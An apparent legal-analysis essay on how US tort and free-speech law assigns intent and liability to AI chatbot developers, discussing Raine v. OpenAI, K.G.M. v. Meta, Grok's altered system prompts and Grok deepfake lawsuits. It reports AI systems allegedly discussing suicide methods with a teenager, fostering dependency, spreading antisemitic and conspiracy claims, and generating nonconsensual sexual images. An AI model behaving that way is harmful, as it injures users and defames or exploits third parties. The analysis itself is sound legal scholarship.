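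The main weakness of the argument from listeners' rights is that users and developers may want different things. Character Technologies, for example, invoked listeners' rights against the mother of Setzer, who was himself a listener. A user who asks about a shop owner wants a true answer and gains nothing from a planted accusation. Brown notes that a right to information might justify regulation, such as a duty to present contrasting views. *Moody* would be an obstacle to that duty if the developer is itself a speaker. A developer that relies only on its users' rights would have a weaker objection if those users wanted the rule.

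### How intent affects a slant and an order

This scholarly disagreement hardly matters when a developer orders a model to say something the developer knows is false, because proving that it intended the message gains the developer no protection. If the output is not speech, the First Amendment does not protect it. If it is the developer's speech, *New York Times v. Sullivan* still allows liability for defamatory statements that the speaker knows are false. Fraud is also unprotected, for example if a company has its chatbot promise customers a guarantee that doesn't exist. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists incitement, true threats and obscenity as other categories of AI output that the First Amendment does not protect.

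A developer may gain some protection if it believed the accusation it had its model make, for example because an engineer copied a mistaken newspaper report into the system prompt. If the model's sentence is the developer's speech, the constitutional limits on defamation claims would help protect that honest mistake.

Whether output counts as speech matters a great deal for accidents. Salib points out that if AI output were protected speech, liability would require fault, such as actual malice or negligence for falsehoods and recklessness for threats. If a court instead held that the output had no protection, states could make developers strictly liable for every false accusation their models generate, which would most benefit the victims of unforeseen errors.

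The general slant raises a separate question from the accusation it led to. A law that penalises a developer for its model's political opinions would normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. After *Moody*, a wish for political balance would not be enough to justify such a law. The developer may have chosen only a broad goal. *Of Slop and Swarms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to write and post the messages. The essay treats protection for such output as an open question. But the man's goal is plainly a political opinion, and a law that punished him for choosing it would punish that opinion even if he wrote none of the messages.

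Austin and Levy would let the state regulate the output. Salib would apply a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, though he accepts that some laws aimed at a viewpoint would fail under either test. A deliberate political slant is probably protected from government penalties as long as it doesn't involve false statements of fact about anyone. Some deliberate falsehoods may be protected too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals. A government has more freedom in choosing which models to buy, as under the federal order on ideological bias in models.

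None of this protects the claim that the shop owner was convicted of fraud, which is a false statement of fact about a real person. The owner could sue over that sentence, though the developer could still keep its slant. The developer also could not rely on the First Amendment to hide how it created the slant. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a public figure suing over a television programme to question its producer about his editorial decisions, because the answers could help prove actual malice.

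## How does tort law separate intended harm from careless harm?

Many people who sue chatbot developers blame a chatbot for harm other than a damaged reputation, such as a psychotic episode or a child's suicide. They rely on general tort law rather than defamation law, which has its own rules of fault. In general tort law, much depends on whether the defendant intended the harm or only failed to take care.

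American courts often take their definition of intent from the Restatement of Torts, a nonbinding summary of the law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Simons (2006), in *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, explains that the third edition keeps tort law's two forms of intent: acting in order to cause a result, and knowing that the result is substantially certain. *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955) involved the second form. A small boy moved a chair as a woman was about to sit on it, and she fell. The Washington Supreme Court ruled that he would be liable if he had known with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he didn't want to hurt her.

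Under either form, the person must intend the consequence, not just the act. Simons mentions a driver who tries to overtake another car on a narrow bend and crashes into it. The driver chose to overtake and may have known it was dangerous, but neither wanted a crash nor thought one substantially certain, so the Restatement treats the driver as reckless. A developer that knowingly cuts its safety tests short to meet a launch date is usually in the same position.

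The third edition puts purpose and knowledge in separate subsections so that courts can require purpose, and not accept knowledge in its place, where they think it right. Some courts already did. In 1994 an Ohio appeals court refused to treat knowledge alone as enough for battery by second-hand smoke. A plaintiff may therefore need to prove more than that a developer knew what would happen.

### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

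Judge Learned Hand turned the test of reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. When the precaution would only reduce the risk, P has to be the reduction.

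In an example with invented figures, 20 million users tell a chatbot about thoughts of self-harm each year, and 200 of them suffer a serious injury that the conversation helped to cause. A court would value each injury at $1 million. The developer could add a safeguard that recognises such conversations and directs the user to a crisis line. This would cost $30 million a year, so B is $1.50 per user. It would prevent a quarter of the injuries, which lowers each user's risk by 1 in 400,000, so P × L is $2.50. Because B is less than P × L, a developer that leaves out the safeguard is negligent.

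The answer can easily change. If the safeguard prevented only a tenth of the injuries, it would save $20 million at a cost of $30 million, and the developer would not be negligent under the formula. The burden also includes what users lose. Suppose the safeguard interrupts three million harmless conversations, many of them with novelists or worried friends, and each interruption costs the user the equivalent of $10. The burden doubles to $60 million, which is more than the $50 million of injuries prevented. The formula is more useful for organising an argument about safeguards than for settling one, because nobody knows the true price of an interrupted conversation and juries seldom see the formula. Judges normally just ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done.

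The formula does not depend on what anyone at the developer wanted. A company that never looked for the risk is negligent if a reasonable company would have found it. A company that calculated that spending $1.50 would prevent $2.50 in expected harm, and chose not to spend it, has consciously disregarded the risk, and a jury could call that reckless.

### Knowing that someone will be hurt

A developer that installs the hypothetical safeguard still expects 150 injuries next year. If that knowledge counted as intent, a company could take the precaution the formula requires and still commit an intentional tort against 150 people.

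Real developers know similar things about their users. Hilbert quotes OpenAI's published estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 900 million weekly users, that is about 630,000 people. The estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the 630,000 would have been ill without it, and some may have found it helpful. But if, for illustration, ChatGPT made the condition worse for one in 10,000 of them, that would be 63 people. OpenAI could then be practically certain of harming somebody without being able to name anyone.

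The Restatement's drafters anticipated this problem in the comments to a 2005 draft, which Simons quotes. They limited substantial certainty to harm to "a particular victim" or to someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area". The 630,000 users are a large class spread across the world, so knowing that some of them will suffer does not amount to intending it. The shop owner who has written to complain is a particular victim, so the reported error can still count as intended.

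This limit hinders plaintiffs who describe a statistical risk as a deliberate injury. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of making ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that it would cause "some users" to suffer depression and psychosis. He also calls their decision to cut safety testing short "intentional". If he proves all of this, he will have good evidence of recklessness, but under the Restatement's limit he will not have shown that anyone intended to injure Brooks himself.

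The ALI Adviser describes a draft rationale for the limit, in which intentional torts involve "aggressive interactions" and their harms differ morally from accidental ones. This rationale supports excluding an ordinary product launch, which is not aggression towards anybody. Simons calls the limit sensible but its wording imperfect, and a hypothetical case illustrates the problem. A blackmailer slips one poisoned bottle of painkillers into a national supplier's stock, hoping only to frighten the manufacturer into paying but knowing that a stranger will almost certainly die. The limit would exclude this death because the potential victims number in the millions and live all over the country, yet nearly everyone would call the death intentional. The number of potential victims therefore can't fully explain why the car maker or the chatbot developer is different from the blackmailer. Part of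 the explanation must be that selling cars is reasonable despite the deaths, while poisoning medicine is not.

But once the definition of intent includes reasonableness, intent is hard to separate from negligence and recklessness. Recklessness seems a better category for a developer that knows people will be hurt and omits a cheap safeguard. The decision is wrong because the company knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it. Calling this recklessness identifies that wrong without treating every company that keeps accident statistics as an intentional wrongdoer.

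The words "localized area" are also hard to apply to online services, whose users may live far apart. A developer that monitors conversations may learn which users are in trouble, but that alone does not make harm to any one of them substantially certain. On the invented figures above, a person who shows signs of psychosis has a 0.01% chance of getting worse because of ChatGPT, so the developer would know who was at risk but not who would be hurt. Now suppose better monitoring picked out 50 accounts whose owners would very probably be seriously harmed if the conversations continued. The class would be small even if the users lived in 30 countries, and staff who read the list and did nothing would be in much the same position as those who ignored the shop owner's letter. It would make little sense for them to escape a finding of intent because the users were spread out.

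Statistical knowledge does matter in another part of tort law. Simons notes that, according to the Restatement on product liability, manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control and know that a predictable number of flawed products will reach the market. Its drafters use this "element of deliberation" to support strict liability for the flaws, without calling the manufacturers intentional wrongdoers.

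### What a finding of intent changes

A plaintiff can recover compensation by proving negligence, but proof of intent or recklessness may also support other claims, such as fraud. Fraud requires that the defendant made a false statement knowingly or recklessly and meant the victim to rely on it. If a developer orders its chatbot to describe a dangerous supplement as safe, a customer who takes the supplement may have a claim for fraud. The customer would normally have to argue negligence or a product defect if the chatbot made up the same advice.

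Intentional infliction of emotional distress, one of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, covers severe distress caused by "extreme and outrageous conduct". Despite the name, recklessness is enough. A plaintiff can therefore use the tort against a developer that consciously ignored a danger, but must still persuade a court that ignoring it was outrageous. The Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that public figures must also prove actual malice, so they can't use the tort to avoid the rules of defamation.

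Punitive damages are often the largest sum a plaintiff can win. California Civil Code section 3294 allows them for "malice", which means either conduct that the defendant intended to cause injury or despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". This is unrelated to actual malice in defamation. According to the CACI model jury instructions, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence. The second kind of malice requires no intent to injure and no particular victim, so it largely removes the advantage that scale gives a developer. Under the Restatement's limit, a company that despicably ignored the danger to 63 unknown people did not intend their injuries, but it could still owe punitive damages to each of them who sued.

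The defendant's state of mind also affects how remote a consequence it is liable for. Simons quotes a draft rule that makes an intentional or reckless wrongdoer liable for "a broader range of harms" than a negligent one. The rule concerns physical harm, which a false accusation can also lead to. Suppose a customer reads that a shop owner is a fraudster, drives to the shop in a fury and attacks a cashier. A developer whose model made up the accusation would probably argue that the attack was too far removed from its carelessness. That argument would be much weaker for someone who ordered the accusation to stir up anger.

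If the user was partly at fault, a negligent developer can usually ask the court to reduce the award. In most states, a jury that puts 40% of the blame on the user would cut $1 million to $600,000. The law is less settled on whether an intentional wrongdoer can get the same reduction. The Restatement takes no position because the question was so controversial, but it does distinguish between a victim who provokes a fight and one who walks absent-mindedly through a dangerous part of town. A user who spends an evening defeating a chatbot's safeguards is more like the victim who provokes a fight, while one who skips the disclaimer is more like the absent-minded walker. A developer that planted a falsehood should hardly be able to seek a reduction because the user believed it.

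Intent can even hurt the plaintiff, because the defendant's insurance may not cover deliberate harm. Under the California Insurance Code's *Section 533* (2023), insurers do not pay for a loss caused by the policyholder's "wilful act", but they remain responsible for negligence. Blank Rome's *California's Bar on Coverage for Willful Acts under Insurance Code Section 533* adds that reckless or grossly negligent conduct generally does not trigger the exclusion, and that an insurer may still pay to defend a claim of intentional harm. Hasan, in *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage*, describes a 2023 federal ruling against a talent agency accused in a lawsuit of deliberately interfering with contracts. The judge held that the exclusion also applied to other claims in that lawsuit, because they were inseparable from the deliberate conduct.

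In California, defendants must pay punitive damages themselves. The court in *City Products Corp. v. Globe Indemnity Co* (1979) reasoned that the damages could not punish a company if its insurer paid them. This matters little to someone suing Google, which can pay from its own funds. But a person suing a small start-up that built a companion app may do better to prove carelessness and collect from the insurer than to prove a deliberate wrong and bankrupt the only defendant.

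### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, accusing it of rushing its GPT-4o model to market without adequate testing. In October they amended their complaint to allege that the company had deliberately relaxed its safeguards twice. A *News Alert* (2025) announcing the amendment describes a change of legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". In TIME, Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the family's lawyers described the change the same way, and noted that it could raise the damages.

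The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that, until May 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users "a space" in which to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, according to the complaint, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The parents say both changes served to keep users engaged.

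The legal claims changed less than the description suggests. The *First Amended Complaint* contains seven: two in strict product liability, two in negligence, one under California's unfair competition law, one for wrongful death, and a survival action, in which the family pursues claims Adam could have brought. None is an intentional tort, and the family could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hurt a user. Intent matters mainly for punitive damages, which California permits in survival actions. Even for those damages, "reckless indifference" might have been enough if it meant conscious disregard. The new allegations may increase what a jury awards, but they don't seem to make possible any claim that was unavailable before.

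The alleged instructions, if authentic and complete, are strong evidence of a deliberate choice but much weaker evidence of a purpose to injure. By the parents' own account, the May 2024 text also included an instruction not to "encourage or enable self-harm". They call this an impossible contradiction, since the model had to stay in the conversation without making matters worse. A contradictory instruction suggests carelessness, or perhaps indifference, but a company that wanted users to come to harm would have had no reason to forbid the model from encouraging self-harm.

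In a statement quoted by Dupré in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, the family's side goes further and promises to prove that OpenAI made its decisions "with full knowledge that they would lead to innocent deaths". This is a claim of substantial certainty, but it runs into the Restatement's limit because it doesn't identify Adam. The parents' allegation that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline and never stopped it might avoid this problem. If they can show that staff saw those signals while he was alive, the question will be what the company knew about Adam in particular. If software recorded the signals but nobody read them, that would prove much less.

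The timing of the changes also matters for causation. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. His parents attribute this to the February change, but a deepening crisis could have produced the same increase. They also say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January, which the February change can't explain. The May 2024 change, which came before he began using ChatGPT regularly, fits the whole history better.

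In November 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint, denying that it caused the death and blaming, among other things, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Arguing that the user was at fault is difficult when the user was a 16-year-old in distress. No court is known to have made findings on either side's account.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury reached a verdict on the deliberate design of social media apps. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use had contributed to her depression and distorted view of her body. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters, not the posts themselves. The companies replied that her medical records showed abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. Michigan Public's *Jury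 orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jurors had to decide only whether her use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the companies had created them.

On 25 March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury also found malice and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google.

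Under California's definition of malice, a jury can find both negligence and malice, because the companies could have failed to take reasonable care and also consciously disregarded the danger. Judge Carolyn Kuhl relied on conscious disregard, the second kind of malice, when she refused in June to overturn the verdict. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Kaley's side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". It also quotes her as finding evidence that Google's YouTube had put its profits ahead of those users' safety. She does not say in either passage that the companies wanted to make children ill.

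Meta filed a notice of appeal against the verdict on 7 July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict also concerned feeds of other people's posts, so it is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a chatbot's sentences. It is better evidence of how plaintiffs can use internal documents. Jurors saw a Meta document stating that the company had to attract children before their teens if it wanted to "win big with teens". A second memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

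Such documents prove that a company intended engagement, which is different from intending injury. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the jury that people who weren't having a good experience would stop using the product. If that were always true, a company that sought engagement would have good reason to avoid harming its users. But people who use a product compulsively can keep returning to it even when it makes them miserable. Their misery is still a side effect that brings the company no benefit. A company that knows about it has intended it only if it was substantially certain to happen to the kind of identifiable victim that the Restatement requires.

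Hilbert would put more weight on the original goal. People choose what every machine-learning system optimises for, so he treats that choice as the founding intentional act and traces responsibility from it. This is a good way to find out who decided what. But deciding to maximise engagement is not the same as intending to cause psychosis, just as the overtaking driver who wanted to save time did not intend to crash.

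Battery offers plaintiffs a closer precedent. Courts disagree about whether the defendant must intend harm or offence, or only the physical contact. Simons prefers the second view and cites an Idaho case in which a piano teacher suddenly touched a student's back to demonstrate a technique. The teacher meant no harm but was still liable for the injury. By analogy, a developer that intended the conversation might be responsible for harm the conversation caused. The analogy breaks down because the student had not agreed to the touch, whereas chatbot users start the conversation themselves. Courts also developed battery to cover physical contact rather than speech.

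The line between engagement and injury is hardest to draw when a company wants its users to become dependent. The Raines allege that OpenAI intentionally designed GPT-4o's features "to foster psychological dependency". If they proved this, and a court accepted dependency as an injury in its own right, OpenAI could no longer call the injury a side effect. The size of its user base would not help either, because the Restatement's limit applies only to substantial certainty. A person who acts with the purpose of causing harm intends that harm, however many people it affects.

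## Whose intent counts when employees, deployers and users all shape an output?

A company can have a purpose only through the people who act for it. Three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on his social network X, show why that purpose can be hard to identify. Each time, a change to Grok's instructions altered what it told the public, and xAI gave an explanation in which no senior person had wanted the result.

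### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok had earlier named both men as leading sources of misinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change and attributed it to an employee who had come from OpenAI. xAI is the only source for who wrote the line and whether a manager knew. Grok's answers about the two men stayed milder after xAI removed the line, and they were still milder in tests in April, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control, which is possible, but an ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

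On 14 May Grok began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player's statistics or a picture of a dog. In a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. Developers rarely admit so plainly that an instruction steered an output.

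xAI's statement didn't name the employee responsible, and the company didn't answer when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed them. The phrase "rogue employee" appears in a reply that Grok generated, not in the passages of xAI's post that CNN quotes. xAI said the edit had bypassed its existing review of prompt changes, but according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the company never explained how the edit went unnoticed at first. Musk had often promoted the same claim about South Africa, which gives outsiders a reason for suspicion but isn't evidence that he knew about the edit.

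The edit may also have had effects its author didn't plan. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". But the source for that wording is Grok's own output, and heise online reports that the original problem had already ended on 14 May, within hours.

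The most extreme incident came on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI was by then publishing Grok's prompts, and a recent version included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line the same day. On 12 July it apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for about 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI didn't call this change unauthorised, and it didn't say who had written the old instructions or approved the update. If its account is right, somebody chose a provocative tone without choosing praise for Hitler, so the incident resembles the general slant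 more than the ordered statement.

### When a company answers for an employee's edit

Calling an employee's edit unauthorised doesn't necessarily protect a developer from liability. American employers are liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer had forbidden the act. The Restatement of Agency, another summary from the American Law Institute, defines that scope to include assigned work and any conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

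Suppose an engineer who maintains a chatbot's system prompt adds a line calling a shop owner a convicted fraudster. If the engineer believes the accusation and thinks the line will make the chatbot more informative, the edit is probably part of the job, even though the engineer skipped the required review. If the engineer made the edit as revenge because the owner is a former landlord, the developer has a good argument that it served no company purpose.

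Some courts would hold the company liable even if an employee changed the chatbot's prompt out of revenge. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened valves on the dry dock holding it, and the dock partly sank. He was serving nobody's purpose, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by returning crew was a foreseeable risk of its activity there. By the same reasoning, abuse of access to the prompt is a foreseeable risk of running a chatbot.

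When a manager approves the edit, the dispute about the scope of the job mostly disappears, because approving prompts is the manager's job. But the approval proves only that the manager intended what they approved. A manager who approves an instruction to distrust mainstream sources has chosen a slant, but a plaintiff would need further evidence that the manager expected a particular falsehood.

A developer can also be negligent itself for letting one person change the prompt alone. This argument was stronger in May than in February, because an employee's edit had just embarrassed xAI and requiring a second person's approval takes little effort. After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. American evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later fix like this to prove negligence, though the plaintiff can use it to show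 that the precaution was feasible if the company denies that.

The difference between a rogue edit and an approved one matters most for punitive damages. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, an employer doesn't owe them merely because an employee acted with malice. An officer, director or "managing agent" must have authorised or ratified the conduct, acted with malice themselves, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others' safety. A managing agent is someone with real discretion over company policy, so a team leader's approval may not be enough.

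### What several employees knew, and what managers left alone

Sometimes no single employee has all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. The First Circuit approved, reasoning that a company that divides its work into small parts shouldn't escape liability because each employee saw only one part. But in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from different employees.

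The disagreement could decide a case about a chatbot in which the engineer who added the line about the shop owner to the prompt believed it, and the support worker who read the owner's proof of innocence didn't know about the line. Combining their knowledge would mean that the company ordered a statement it knew was false, although no employee lied. The D.C. Circuit's approach seems better for claims that depend on dishonesty, and the rule that a public figure must prove actual malice by individuals supports it. The company can still be negligent for failing to connect the owner's letter with the prompt. Only knowledge can be combined in this way, so if no employee wanted to hurt the owner, the company had no such purpose either.

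If the edit was approved, the plaintiff may not need to combine what different employees knew. A manager who had read both the new line and the letter would have known everything that mattered.

Managers can also adopt a rogue edit after the fact, which is known in law as ratification. This normally requires that they know the important facts and then act in a way that signals consent. If they discover on Monday that an engineer added the accusation on Friday, and keep it because the controversy is attracting users, a court could treat the edit as authorised from the start and hold the company responsible for what the chatbot told people over the weekend. A letter of complaint, by contrast, helps a claimant only with later statements.

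Defamation law has a version of this idea. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote a libel about a woman on a tavern's toilet wall, and the bartender was slow to remove it after her husband complained. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owners had adopted the libel by leaving it there. A developer that knows about an unauthorized line in its system prompt has at least as much control over that text as the tavern's owners had over their wall.

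It would be hard to prove that xAI ratified Grok's May outputs, because the company quickly restored the prompt and disowned the edit. The February incident is less clear. Nobody has shown that, after the line was removed, managers trained Grok to give similar answers, but if they did, that training would be a new decision of their own, and one employee's actions would no longer explain the result.

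### Users who ask for the harm

In the winter of 2025–26, the instructions at issue came from users on X. They could tag Grok under someone's photograph with a request such as "Remove her clothes", and the altered picture would appear in a public reply. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The plaintiffs' case is that xAI chose to let Grok make such pictures, so they don't need to claim that anyone at xAI asked for a picture of them.

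Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. Her claims include defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026), and she told Fortune that the damage was "completely foreseeable". Newsday reported that xAI had the case moved to federal court and sued her in Texas the same day, arguing that its user agreement required her to sue there. The New York judge denied her an immediate order against the images. By July the judge had also refused to delay the transfer to Texas while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). These rulings do not decide who is to blame for the pictures.

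*Doe v. xAI*, a proposed class action, began in California on 23 January. Hendrix's (2026) *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* describes how the lead plaintiff posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Her claims cover nearly the whole range of fault. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists product defects, negligence, defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Four people are now suing, and KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three of them had complained to X about the images. xAI, which Musk merged into SpaceX in February and renamed SpaceXAI in July, asked the judge to pause the case or send it to Texas. The judge declined, according to Law360's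 *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

The company has set out more of its defence in London, where Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing it for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Users had made sexualised images of her, including a video in which she was chloroformed. Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), argued in its written defence of 29 October that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It had removed the video, and it argued that sensible viewers would recognise the images it left up as fictitious.

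Asato answers that SpaceXSI "wants to have it both ways". She says the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If so, the argument about prompts accounts for only part of each image. A user who typed "Remove her clothes" chose the victim and the idea, but any details the software added came from a system the company designed. This is Asato's reading of the defence, and no reported ruling has yet addressed it.

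Virginia and Oregon go further. In suits filed on 23 November 2026, they allege that Musk and colleagues made a business decision to remove standard safeguards and promote a "spicy mode" to win users for Grok. Virginia's complaint alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The states also accuse the company of lying about how safe Grok was. The Virginia Attorney General's Office presents this alleged deception as a central part of its case in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*. That choice is shrewd because the company made the assurances itself and can't blame them on a user's prompt. SpaceX didn't immediately comment on the suits.

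Copyright law suggests what the states would have to prove to show that the company wanted the harm. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that file-sharing companies could be liable for their users' piracy if they had distributed the software with the aim of promoting piracy. Advertising plans and internal messages showed that aim. The companies' failure to build filters supported the case but wouldn't have been enough alone. By analogy, the absence of a safeguard in Grok is weak proof of purpose. The "spicy mode" is better proof, but of a purpose to make nude images, which adults can consent to. The company could have expected users to undress strangers in images without wanting them to. An internal message showing that the company accepted that result for the sake of growth would be strong evidence of conscious disregard.

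Warnings help show what the company expected. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wrote that fifteen groups had asked for an investigation of Grok's image generator in August 2025, more than four months before the surge. The groups had addressed the authorities, so a plaintiff would still have to prove that the right people at xAI read the complaint. After xAI announced restrictions in January, Reuters found that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. This is good evidence about the safeguards but weaker evidence of what xAI's employees knew, because they may never see what a user types into a prompt.

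A developer can be at fault even when the user is too. In July xAI sued a man who had allegedly used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Even if xAI is right about him, it may still have been negligent, because in tort law a third person's deliberate wrong normally doesn't excuse the defendant when the risk of that wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

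### The user's tool and the developer's instructions

A recent ruling on shopping software gives developers some support for treating the user as the one who acts. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and obtained an injunction, which the Ninth Circuit vacated on 4 August 2026. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

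Perplexity's servers help guide the assistant, receiving its screenshots and sending back directions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the opinion included in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, which kept entering Facebook with its users' passwords after Facebook told it to stop, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges treated Perplexity's case differently because Comet's users reach Amazon through their own computers. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, says questions about the AI's "intent" became irrelevant once the court classed the assistant as a tool.

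A chatbot developer could cite the ruling to argue that users produce the outputs, but that would do little to help in a defamation case. The hacking law concerns who gained access to a computer, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Even if a chatbot is the user's tool, its developer could still be liable, just as a carmaker is liable for bad brakes. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Goldman expects courts to look closely at what providers do to help their users, and to treat a provider as the legal actor once it crosses some "currently invisible line". Rewriting a user's request to make the result more graphic could well cross that line.

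### Deployers, fine-tuners and the division of damages

Other companies may stand between the developer and the user. The opening paragraph of Baltimore's complaint against Musk's companies describes x.AI as Grok's developer and X as its distributor (City of Baltimore, 2026). A separate class action on behalf of children, announced in Lieff Cabraser's *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026), alleges that xAI also profited by licensing its image generator to outside apps. The plaintiffs later added Stability AI, which releases models for anyone to download, as a defendant. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says the company released models without adequate safeguards and that other people allegedly used them to build "nudify" apps.

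A developer that licenses its model over the internet can cut off an app after a complaint, so leaving the app connected is some evidence of the developer's state of mind. A developer that has released a model for download can't recall the copies, so a court would have to look mainly at what it knew and did before the release. In both cases, the maker of an app advertised for undressing people has a purpose of its own, and Minnesota has passed a law aimed at such tools.

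A deployer can also supply the intent in a case of defamation. If its system prompt tells the model to call the shop owner a fraudster, the developer may only have sold a model that follows instructions. Intent is harder to assign when a deployer fine-tunes the model because, as Graham and colleagues found, the effects can spread to other subjects. A deployer that gave a finance app a free-market slant would have chosen that slant, but neither it nor the developer would have chosen the changes on other subjects. The deployer might be negligent for failing to test the result, and the developer for failing to warn of the risk.

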